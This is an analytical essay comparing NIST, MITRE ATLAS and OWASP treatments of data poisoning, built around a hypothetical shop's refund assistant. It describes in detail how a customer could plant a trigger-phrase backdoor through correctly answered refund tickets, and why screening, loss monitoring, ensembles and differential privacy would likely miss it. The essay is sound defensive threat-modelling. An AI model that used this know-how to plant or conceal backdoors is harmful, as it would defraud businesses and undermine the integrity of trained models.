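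Poisoning's fifth place on the list matters less than whether the shop trains anything. If it only sent questions to a vendor's model, the vendor would be responsible for most of the training data. *MITRE ATLAS*, a practitioner's reference page, criticises ATLAS because many of its techniques are out of scope for companies that build on a commercial model, and because the matrix can overwhelm them. The criticism is fair for the training entries but less fair for the rest, since Cunningham and Dotter report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a phase of work that expanded the coverage of agents and language models.

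The team also has to decide which systems to include. OWASP notes in its guide to development-time threats that when a model keeps learning from live data, part of the training data sits in the running system and needs protection there. The shop's ticket software is therefore part of the training pipeline, though the people who run it may not know that.

### Describing the attacker

NIST's dimensions let people describe particular attackers instead of a general risk of poisoning. For example, a customer might want refunds for orders that don't qualify. Under NIST's scheme, this goal is an integrity violation, because the customer wants a specific wrong output and needs the assistant to keep working.

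As a customer, the attacker controls some training data but can't write the staff's replies, a restriction NIST calls a label limit. The attacker can get around this because the shop refunds any order that a customer cancels within an hour. The attacker places 60 orders, cancels each within minutes and puts the phrase "violet harbour nine" in every request. Staff correctly approve all 60. The attacker hopes that the next version of the model will associate the phrase with refunds and approve a false claim that contains it.

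The plan might fail because each of those tickets also contains a good reason for a refund, and the model may learn the reason instead of the phrase. Nobody knows how many tickets this attacker would need. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 examples to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, but they wrote both the requests and the answers.

The attacker's knowledge depends partly on what the shop publishes. If its engineering blog names the model, the attacker can download the same one, fine-tune it on invented tickets and estimate how many poisoned tickets the attack needs. That makes the attack grey-box, even though the attacker never sees the shop's data.

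Two other people could pursue the same goal with different means:

| | Customer | Contractor who answers tickets | Publisher of the downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they control | The customer's half of some tickets | The replies, which serve as labels | The weights |
| What they can't do | Write the replies | Change the downloaded model | See or change the tickets |
| What they know | Perhaps which model the shop uses | Refund rules and review habits | The model in full |
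| NIST class | Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Model poisoning (.051) |

NIST includes the label limit and the clean-label backdoor (.021) only in its taxonomy for predictive AI, and the assistant is generative. But an analyst can reasonably borrow both, because a refund decision is a choice between yes and no. Without the label limit, the customer and the contractor would look like the same kind of attacker.

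### Tracing the path and attaching controls

ATLAS supplies the steps, and MITRE links many of them to numbered mitigations. This is the customer's attack:

| Step | ATLAS entry | Linked mitigations that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's engineering blog | AML.T0000 | Limit Public Release of Information (M0000) |
| Practise on a copy of the model | AML.T0005 | Limit Public Release of Information (M0000) |
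| Open customer accounts | AML.T0021 | Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (M0019) |
| File the tickets and wait for the next training run | AML.T0020 | Seven, listed below |
| Try the phrase once | AML.T0042 | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (M0004) |
| Use the phrase in false claims | AML.T0043.004 | Validate AI Model (M0008) |
| Collect the money | AML.T0048 | None |

Some of these controls are weak. MITRE warns in its text for M0004 that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests, and this attacker needs only one test. MITRE lists five mitigations for the step that uses the trigger, but only M0008 suits a language model. The other four have "Predictive AI" in their names and concern inputs such as altered images.

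The last row shows the most important gap. Requiring a person to approve large refunds would limit the loss whether or not anyone found the backdoor. ATLAS has such a control, Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (M0029), but MITRE links it to entries for an agent's use of tools, not to poisoning, so the team will find the control only if they also record the refund as AML.T0053, the entry for getting an agent to use a tool. They can find it more directly through OWASP's Excessive Agency entry.

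If the attacker makes 20 false claims a day and staff review refunds weekly, a limit of $100 allows a loss of 20 × 7 × $100 = $14,000 between reviews. A limit of $20 reduces that to $2,800.

MITRE links seven mitigations to Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). They would affect the customer's attack very differently:

| Mitigation | What the shop would do | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Limit Model Artifact Release (M0001) | Keep the tickets and the tuned model private | Little, because the attacker wrote the tickets |
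| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) | Restrict who can edit stored tickets | None, because the attacker uses the ordinary form |
| Sanitize Training Data (M0007) | Screen tickets before each training run | May find the phrase |
| Validate AI Model (M0008) | Test the tuned model for triggers and drift | May find the phrase, with luck |
| AI Bill of Materials (M0023) | List the model and data behind each version | Helps after discovery |
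| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025) | Record each ticket's account, date and edits | Helps after discovery |
| AI Red Team (M0035) | Plant a harmless phrase and see who notices | Tests the other controls |

MITRE also labels each mitigation with the project phases where it applies and with a category (policy, AI engineering or ordinary cybersecurity). These labels help a manager assign the work. For example, M0007 belongs to whoever prepares the data, and M0008 to whoever evaluates the model.

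The shop could use the red-team exercise to estimate how many tickets an attacker needs, which the threat model left open and no framework can supply. Staff could add 20, 60 and 200 tickets with their own test phrase to copies of the training data, fine-tune a model on each copy and count how often the phrase produces an undeserved refund.

### What a team with one scheme would miss

A team that used only OWASP's list would know that poisoning matters but not who could do the poisoning. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends vetting data vendors rigorously, but the shop has no data vendor, and that advice wouldn't prompt the team to ask which half of a ticket an outsider can write.

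If the team used only NIST's taxonomy, it would understand the customer and the contractor well but could overlook the blog post and the test claim, which an attacker could also use to interfere. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so the threat model would omit a trainee who wrongly approved every refund for a week, even though the assistant could learn the same bad habit from the trainee as from an attacker.

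ATLAS gives the same identifier, AML.T0020, to the customer's poisoning and the contractor's. A team using only ATLAS might decide to double-check the staff's replies. That would help against the contractor but not the customer, because the replies to the customer's tickets are correct.

The schemes overlap enough that a skilled analyst could find all of this with any one of them, or with none. Their value is in the questions they prompt, which an experienced team may already ask.

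### Cleaning the data

All three schemes recommend removing poisoned examples before training. NIST calls this data sanitisation, MITRE lists it as M0007, and OWASP's 2025 entry suggests anomaly detection. The idea, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, is that poisoned examples usually differ from ordinary ones. One early method adds each example to the training set in turn and rejects it if the model becomes less accurate.

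That method would pass the customer's tickets, because each is a correct answer to a real request. The shop could instead look for phrases that go with refunds unusually often. Suppose staff approve 30% of refund requests. If "violet harbour nine" had nothing to do with the outcome, the chance of 60 approvals out of 60 would be

> 0.3⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³²

so the phrase would stand out. But so would "I ordered this ten minutes ago", which goes with refunds for a good reason. The screen produces a list of suspicious phrases, and a person has to go through it. An attacker who chose "as I told Karen on the phone" would probably get past that person.

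Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is small and stealthy. The 60 tickets are 0.3% of the shop's data.

OWASP's advice to monitor training loss has the same weakness. If ordinary tickets had an average loss of 1 and the poisoned ones 2, the overall average would be 0.997 × 1 + 0.003 × 2 = 1.003, a change nobody would notice. The customer's tickets would change the average even less, because the replies are typical of the staff.

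### Training that tolerates some bad data

NIST's taxonomy covers robust training more fully than the other two schemes. Robust training changes how the model learns so that a few bad examples have less influence. One approach Vassilev and colleagues describe is to train several models and combine their predictions by voting.

Suppose the shop divides its tickets at random into five groups, fine-tunes a model on each and issues a refund only if at least three models agree. Each group gets about 12 of the 60 poisoned tickets. If a model needs about 50 to learn the phrase, the attacker needs around 250 in total. This defense works only if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because the share is still 0.3% in every group. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number matters more.

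Voting would require the shop to run five models, each trained on only a fifth of the data. It also would not protect against a backdoor planted by the publisher of the downloaded model, because all five models would start with it.

*Differential privacy* is another option. It adds random noise during training to limit how much any one example can change the result. In its basic form, the guarantee for a group of k examples is

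> P(outcome with the k examples) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome without them)

where ε is a number that the developer chooses, and a smaller ε means more noise. With ε = 0.1, one ticket can make any outcome at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 times as likely. For 60 tickets the limit is e⁶ ≈ 403 times, which is hardly a guarantee at all. Lowering ε would help, but Vassilev and colleagues note that differentially private models may be less accurate.

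NIST also describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. It falls back largely on access controls, data checks and records of where the data came from, which is close to the advice in MITRE ATLAS and OWASP.

### Inspecting the finished model

The shop could test its tuned model for backdoors, as MITRE suggests in M0008 and OWASP suggests in its red-team advice, but it couldn't realistically find the trigger phrase by guessing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 32 years.

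Better methods use the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe some that reconstruct a likely trigger from the model and others that train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The shop can try these because it has the weights, but a customer of a closed model can't. However, researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, and an apparent trigger may be a natural pattern in the tickets.

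MITRE is suitably modest in parts of its wording for M0008, such as where it says that robust evaluation "can help increase confidence" that nobody has poisoned the model. But elsewhere in the same file, in the text for poisoned models, MITRE tells developers to "ensure" that a model does not respond to triggers, which no known test can guarantee.

### Checking where things came from

OWASP's 2025 entry emphasizes provenance most. Its first measure is to track the origins and changes of all data, for example with CycloneDX, OWASP's standard format for listing a system's components. Another measure is to keep datasets under version control, so that a team can see what changed between two training runs.

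Provenance records wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the tickets really did come from a customer, but they would make the clean-up much faster. Once staff discover the phrase, they can find the accounts that used it, remove everything those accounts submitted and identify which monthly versions of the model were trained on the tickets.

MITRE's Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) checks the hashes of downloaded files. This helps with the downloaded model but not with the tickets, which have no publisher to supply a hash. MITRE accordingly links M0014 to supply-chain compromise and not to AML.T0020.

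The links are incomplete. M0014 appears under AI Supply Chain Compromise in general (AML.T0010) and under its sub-technique for data, but not under its sub-technique for models (AML.T0010.003). A team that looked up only the model entry would find Code Signing (M0013) but miss the hash check in M0014, so it helps to read the parent technique's mitigations as well.

Some of OWASP's ten measures have little to do with poisoning. One is to use retrieval to reduce hallucinations, and another is to fine-tune on specific datasets to get more accurate answers. Both may be good advice, but retrieval gives an attacker another place to plant false text, and fine-tuning is what made the shop vulnerable to its customers. A team that scored itself by the number of measures it had adopted could therefore increase its risk while improving its score.

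Vassilev and colleagues give the most broadly useful advice, which is to treat any model as untrusted. For the shop, that means a lower refund limit, a cap per account and a person who reviews unusual patterns, none of which requires finding the poisoned data.

### Who uses the schemes

Plenty of evidence shows that people use all three schemes. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 list in its first 48 hours. *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), a report by the security firm Intrinsec, describes attacks on language model systems step by step, with ATLAS identifiers for the AI-specific steps and ATT&CK identifiers for the rest. Intrinsec found the most public reports for supply-chain attacks and the abuse of tools and agents.

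Companies also contribute case studies to ATLAS. The security firm Trend Micro found 1,453 AI models in container registries, which store packaged software, and submitted a case study (AML.CS0028) that it describes as data poisoning of a model hosted in the cloud. If the attacker in such a case changed the stored model but not its training data, NIST would call it model poisoning, so organizations that use the same catalogue may still use different terms for the same attack.

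Threat-intelligence tools also include the identifiers. Organisations use MISP, an open-source tool, to exchange information about attacks. A 2024 record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, contains ATLAS techniques in a machine-readable form for MISP, so analysts can tag reports with them.

The link to NIST and to formal standards is weaker. *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), from FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share security information, has its own entry for poisoning and uses NIST's name only for a section on evasion attacks. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview*, the guide's founder, Rob van der Veer, is working on ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard for AI security, and on standards for the EU's AI Act. His work could bring OWASP's ideas into formal standards, but those standards may not classify poisoning as OWASP does.

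NIST, MITRE and OWASP also refer to one another's work. In September 2026, OWASP released a crosswalk that matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ATLAS, according to its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). An April copy of the project's introduction, *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, lists 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. MITRE's text for M0035 cites OWASP's red-teaming guide and NIST's profile for generative AI.

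### Adoption and better threat models

None of this shows that a framework led anyone to a better threat model. A download shows interest. A tag shows that an analyst found a label, but a team could correctly tag every item in a poor threat model.

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same description of a system with known weaknesses, let only one group use a framework, and compare how many weaknesses each group found, how many false ones it reported and how long it took. For poisoning, they could use the shop's assistant as the system and check whether the analysts noticed that customers can write half of each ticket.

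ATLAS also lists data poisoning as AML.T0020, but practical tools for testing it may lag behind the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on playbooks and code that let defenders imitate attacks on their own systems. The first scenarios covered prompt injection against company chatbots, which is a sensible place to start because an injection test takes minutes, while a poisoning test needs a training run.

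### Numbers that change their meaning

OWASP's numbers are ranks, so they move with each edition. Each of the numbers that poisoning has held has had three meanings:

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |

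The research organisation RAND matches security controls to OWASP's risks using the 2023 numbers, but doesn't give the year. For example, it lists automated anomaly detection as a control for "LLM04: Model Denial of Service". The name identifies the risk, but if someone copied only "LLM04" into a spreadsheet, a colleague using the 2025 list would conclude that RAND recommends the control against poisoning.

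Links can mislead in the same way. OWASP's old web address for Model Denial of Service now leads to its 2025 entry on poisoning. A reader who follows an old footnote about denial of service will arrive at the poisoning entry, with no sign that the link's destination has changed.

MITRE doesn't renumber techniques by rank, but its identifiers also go out of date. In July 2026 it merged three entries and dropped AML.T0019 (Publish Poisoned Datasets) and AML.T0058 (Publish Poisoned Models). A 2025 copy of the MISP library refers to AML.T0019 in its entry for Domains, which covers buying an expired web domain to poison a dataset. The copy also puts Domains under the Discovery tactic, while MITRE lists it under Resource Development. An analyst who relied on the Discovery tag would place the domain purchase after the break-in, although it comes well before.

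Names also change. OWASP's Japanese translation of the 2025 poisoning entry calls AML.T0018 "Backdoor ML Model". MITRE now calls it "Manipulate AI Model" and includes malware and altered chat templates under it, so an older mapping to that identifier covers more than its author intended.

The schemes' cross-references can be outdated or wrong. On July 31, 2026, MITRE added a mitigation that cites OWASP's "LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption". Three days later, OWASP published a new list in which that risk is LLM06. In MITRE's text for Generative AI Guardrails, a link labelled "AI Telemetry Logging" leads to M0021, a different mitigation, instead of M0024.

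Teams that record the edition will catch these changes only if they also compare dates when a new release comes out. MITRE's data file gives a modification date for each entry. The date at the top of the file is less reliable. In release 2026.07 it is May 27, 2026, although MITRE rewrote AML.T0020 on July 31, so software that checked only the top date would miss the rewrite.

### Matches that lose information

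Categories in two schemes rarely match one to one. An analyst who looks up the OWASP equivalent of NIST's clean-label backdoor (.021) gets LLM05, but mapping LLM05 back to NIST gives all eight of NIST's poisoning identifiers, so the specific attack type is lost. An analyst can quickly test any crosswalk by following it in both directions and checking whether it returns to the starting point.

Broad rows make this worse. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project, has a single row for supply chains, models, datasets and deployment. It matches the row to two risks on OWASP's 2025 list, one on OWASP's list for agents and four ATLAS techniques, two of which are no longer in ATLAS. It also matches the row to all four functions of NIST's framework for managing AI risk (govern, map, measure and manage), which doesn't tell a team which part to read. According to the project's notes, the rows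 match whole subject areas, with more specific matches added by keyword. Matching by keyword is risky because many different ATLAS techniques have "poisoning" in their names.

Scores based on crosswalks can give teams false confidence. The April introduction to OWASP's crosswalk invites teams to "score your coverage in 60 seconds" by choosing the frameworks they already implement. A team can use such a score to find a whole subject it has forgotten, but not to learn whether a control works against a particular attacker. The shop could truthfully report that it has a control for AML.T0020 because it restricts access to stored tickets, while the customer kept filing poisoned tickets through the public form.

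### Techniques with no defence behind them

MITRE's D3FEND catalogue shows another way a mapping can fail. It connects attacks and defences through *artifacts*, which are things both act on, such as files or network connections. If an attack changes a certain type of file and a defence checks the same type, D3FEND can infer that the defence may help.

MITRE's D3FEND does not connect ATLAS's poisoning techniques to defences. On August 24, 2026, its pages for AML.T0020, *Erode Dataset Integrity* (AML.T0059) and *Poison AI Model* (AML.T0018.000) listed no artifacts and therefore no defences. The *Poison AI Model* page also included a request for contributions. D3FEND still had pages for AML.T0019 and AML.T0058, which ATLAS no longer contains, and those listed nothing either.

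An empty D3FEND page means that nobody has filled it in. ATLAS, which MITRE also maintains, lists seven mitigations for the same technique, so a tool that relied on D3FEND would wrongly report that no defence exists. A team should record such a result as "not mapped" and look for defences in other sources.

ATLAS lists no mitigation for Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), its entry for a tampered chat template, though it lists four for the parent technique. One of the four, code signing, would help if the signature covers the template as well as the weights.

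MITRE's only mitigation for publishing a poisoned dataset (AML.T0115.000) is for sites that host datasets to inspect submissions before listing them, so the shop couldn't use it. A spreadsheet would show that the technique has a control, but only someone who read MITRE's text would see that another organisation has to apply it.

### What the authors say the schemes are for

Many of these criticisms concern things the authors never promised. Vassilev and colleagues want NIST's taxonomy to provide a common language and inform later standards and practice guides, and they call it a starting point that isn't exhaustive. They also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the organisation. It would be unfair to fault the taxonomy for not setting out what the shop should fix first.

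This defence works less well for the errors in NIST's index, because a common language needs stable, consistent names. An identifier that fits two headings is therefore a fault by NIST's own criterion.

MITRE's description of a red-team exercise shows how it expects people to use ATLAS. The team first documents the system, its data flows and the points where outsiders can reach its training data. It then defines the attacker's objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources and constraints, which largely overlap with NIST's dimensions. Finally, it uses ATLAS to find relevant techniques and does its own ranking of them by likelihood and severity. MITRE therefore does not claim that a list of ATLAS identifiers is a threat model.

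Monthly releases made ATLAS identifiers less stable, but they let MITRE add new attacks such as template tampering sooner. Teams that want current techniques have to accept some maintenance, but those that need identifiers to stay the same for years, for example in contracts, should cite a fixed edition.

OWASP describes its crosswalk as a way to see which controls address a risk, find gaps in coverage and turn its guidance into a security programme. The crosswalk can help find gaps even if some matches are loose, because a blank row is still a reason to investigate. A full row needs more care, since a loosely matched control may not stop the attack. The shop could usefully check whether each control listed for poisoning would have stopped a customer with 60 correctly answered tickets.
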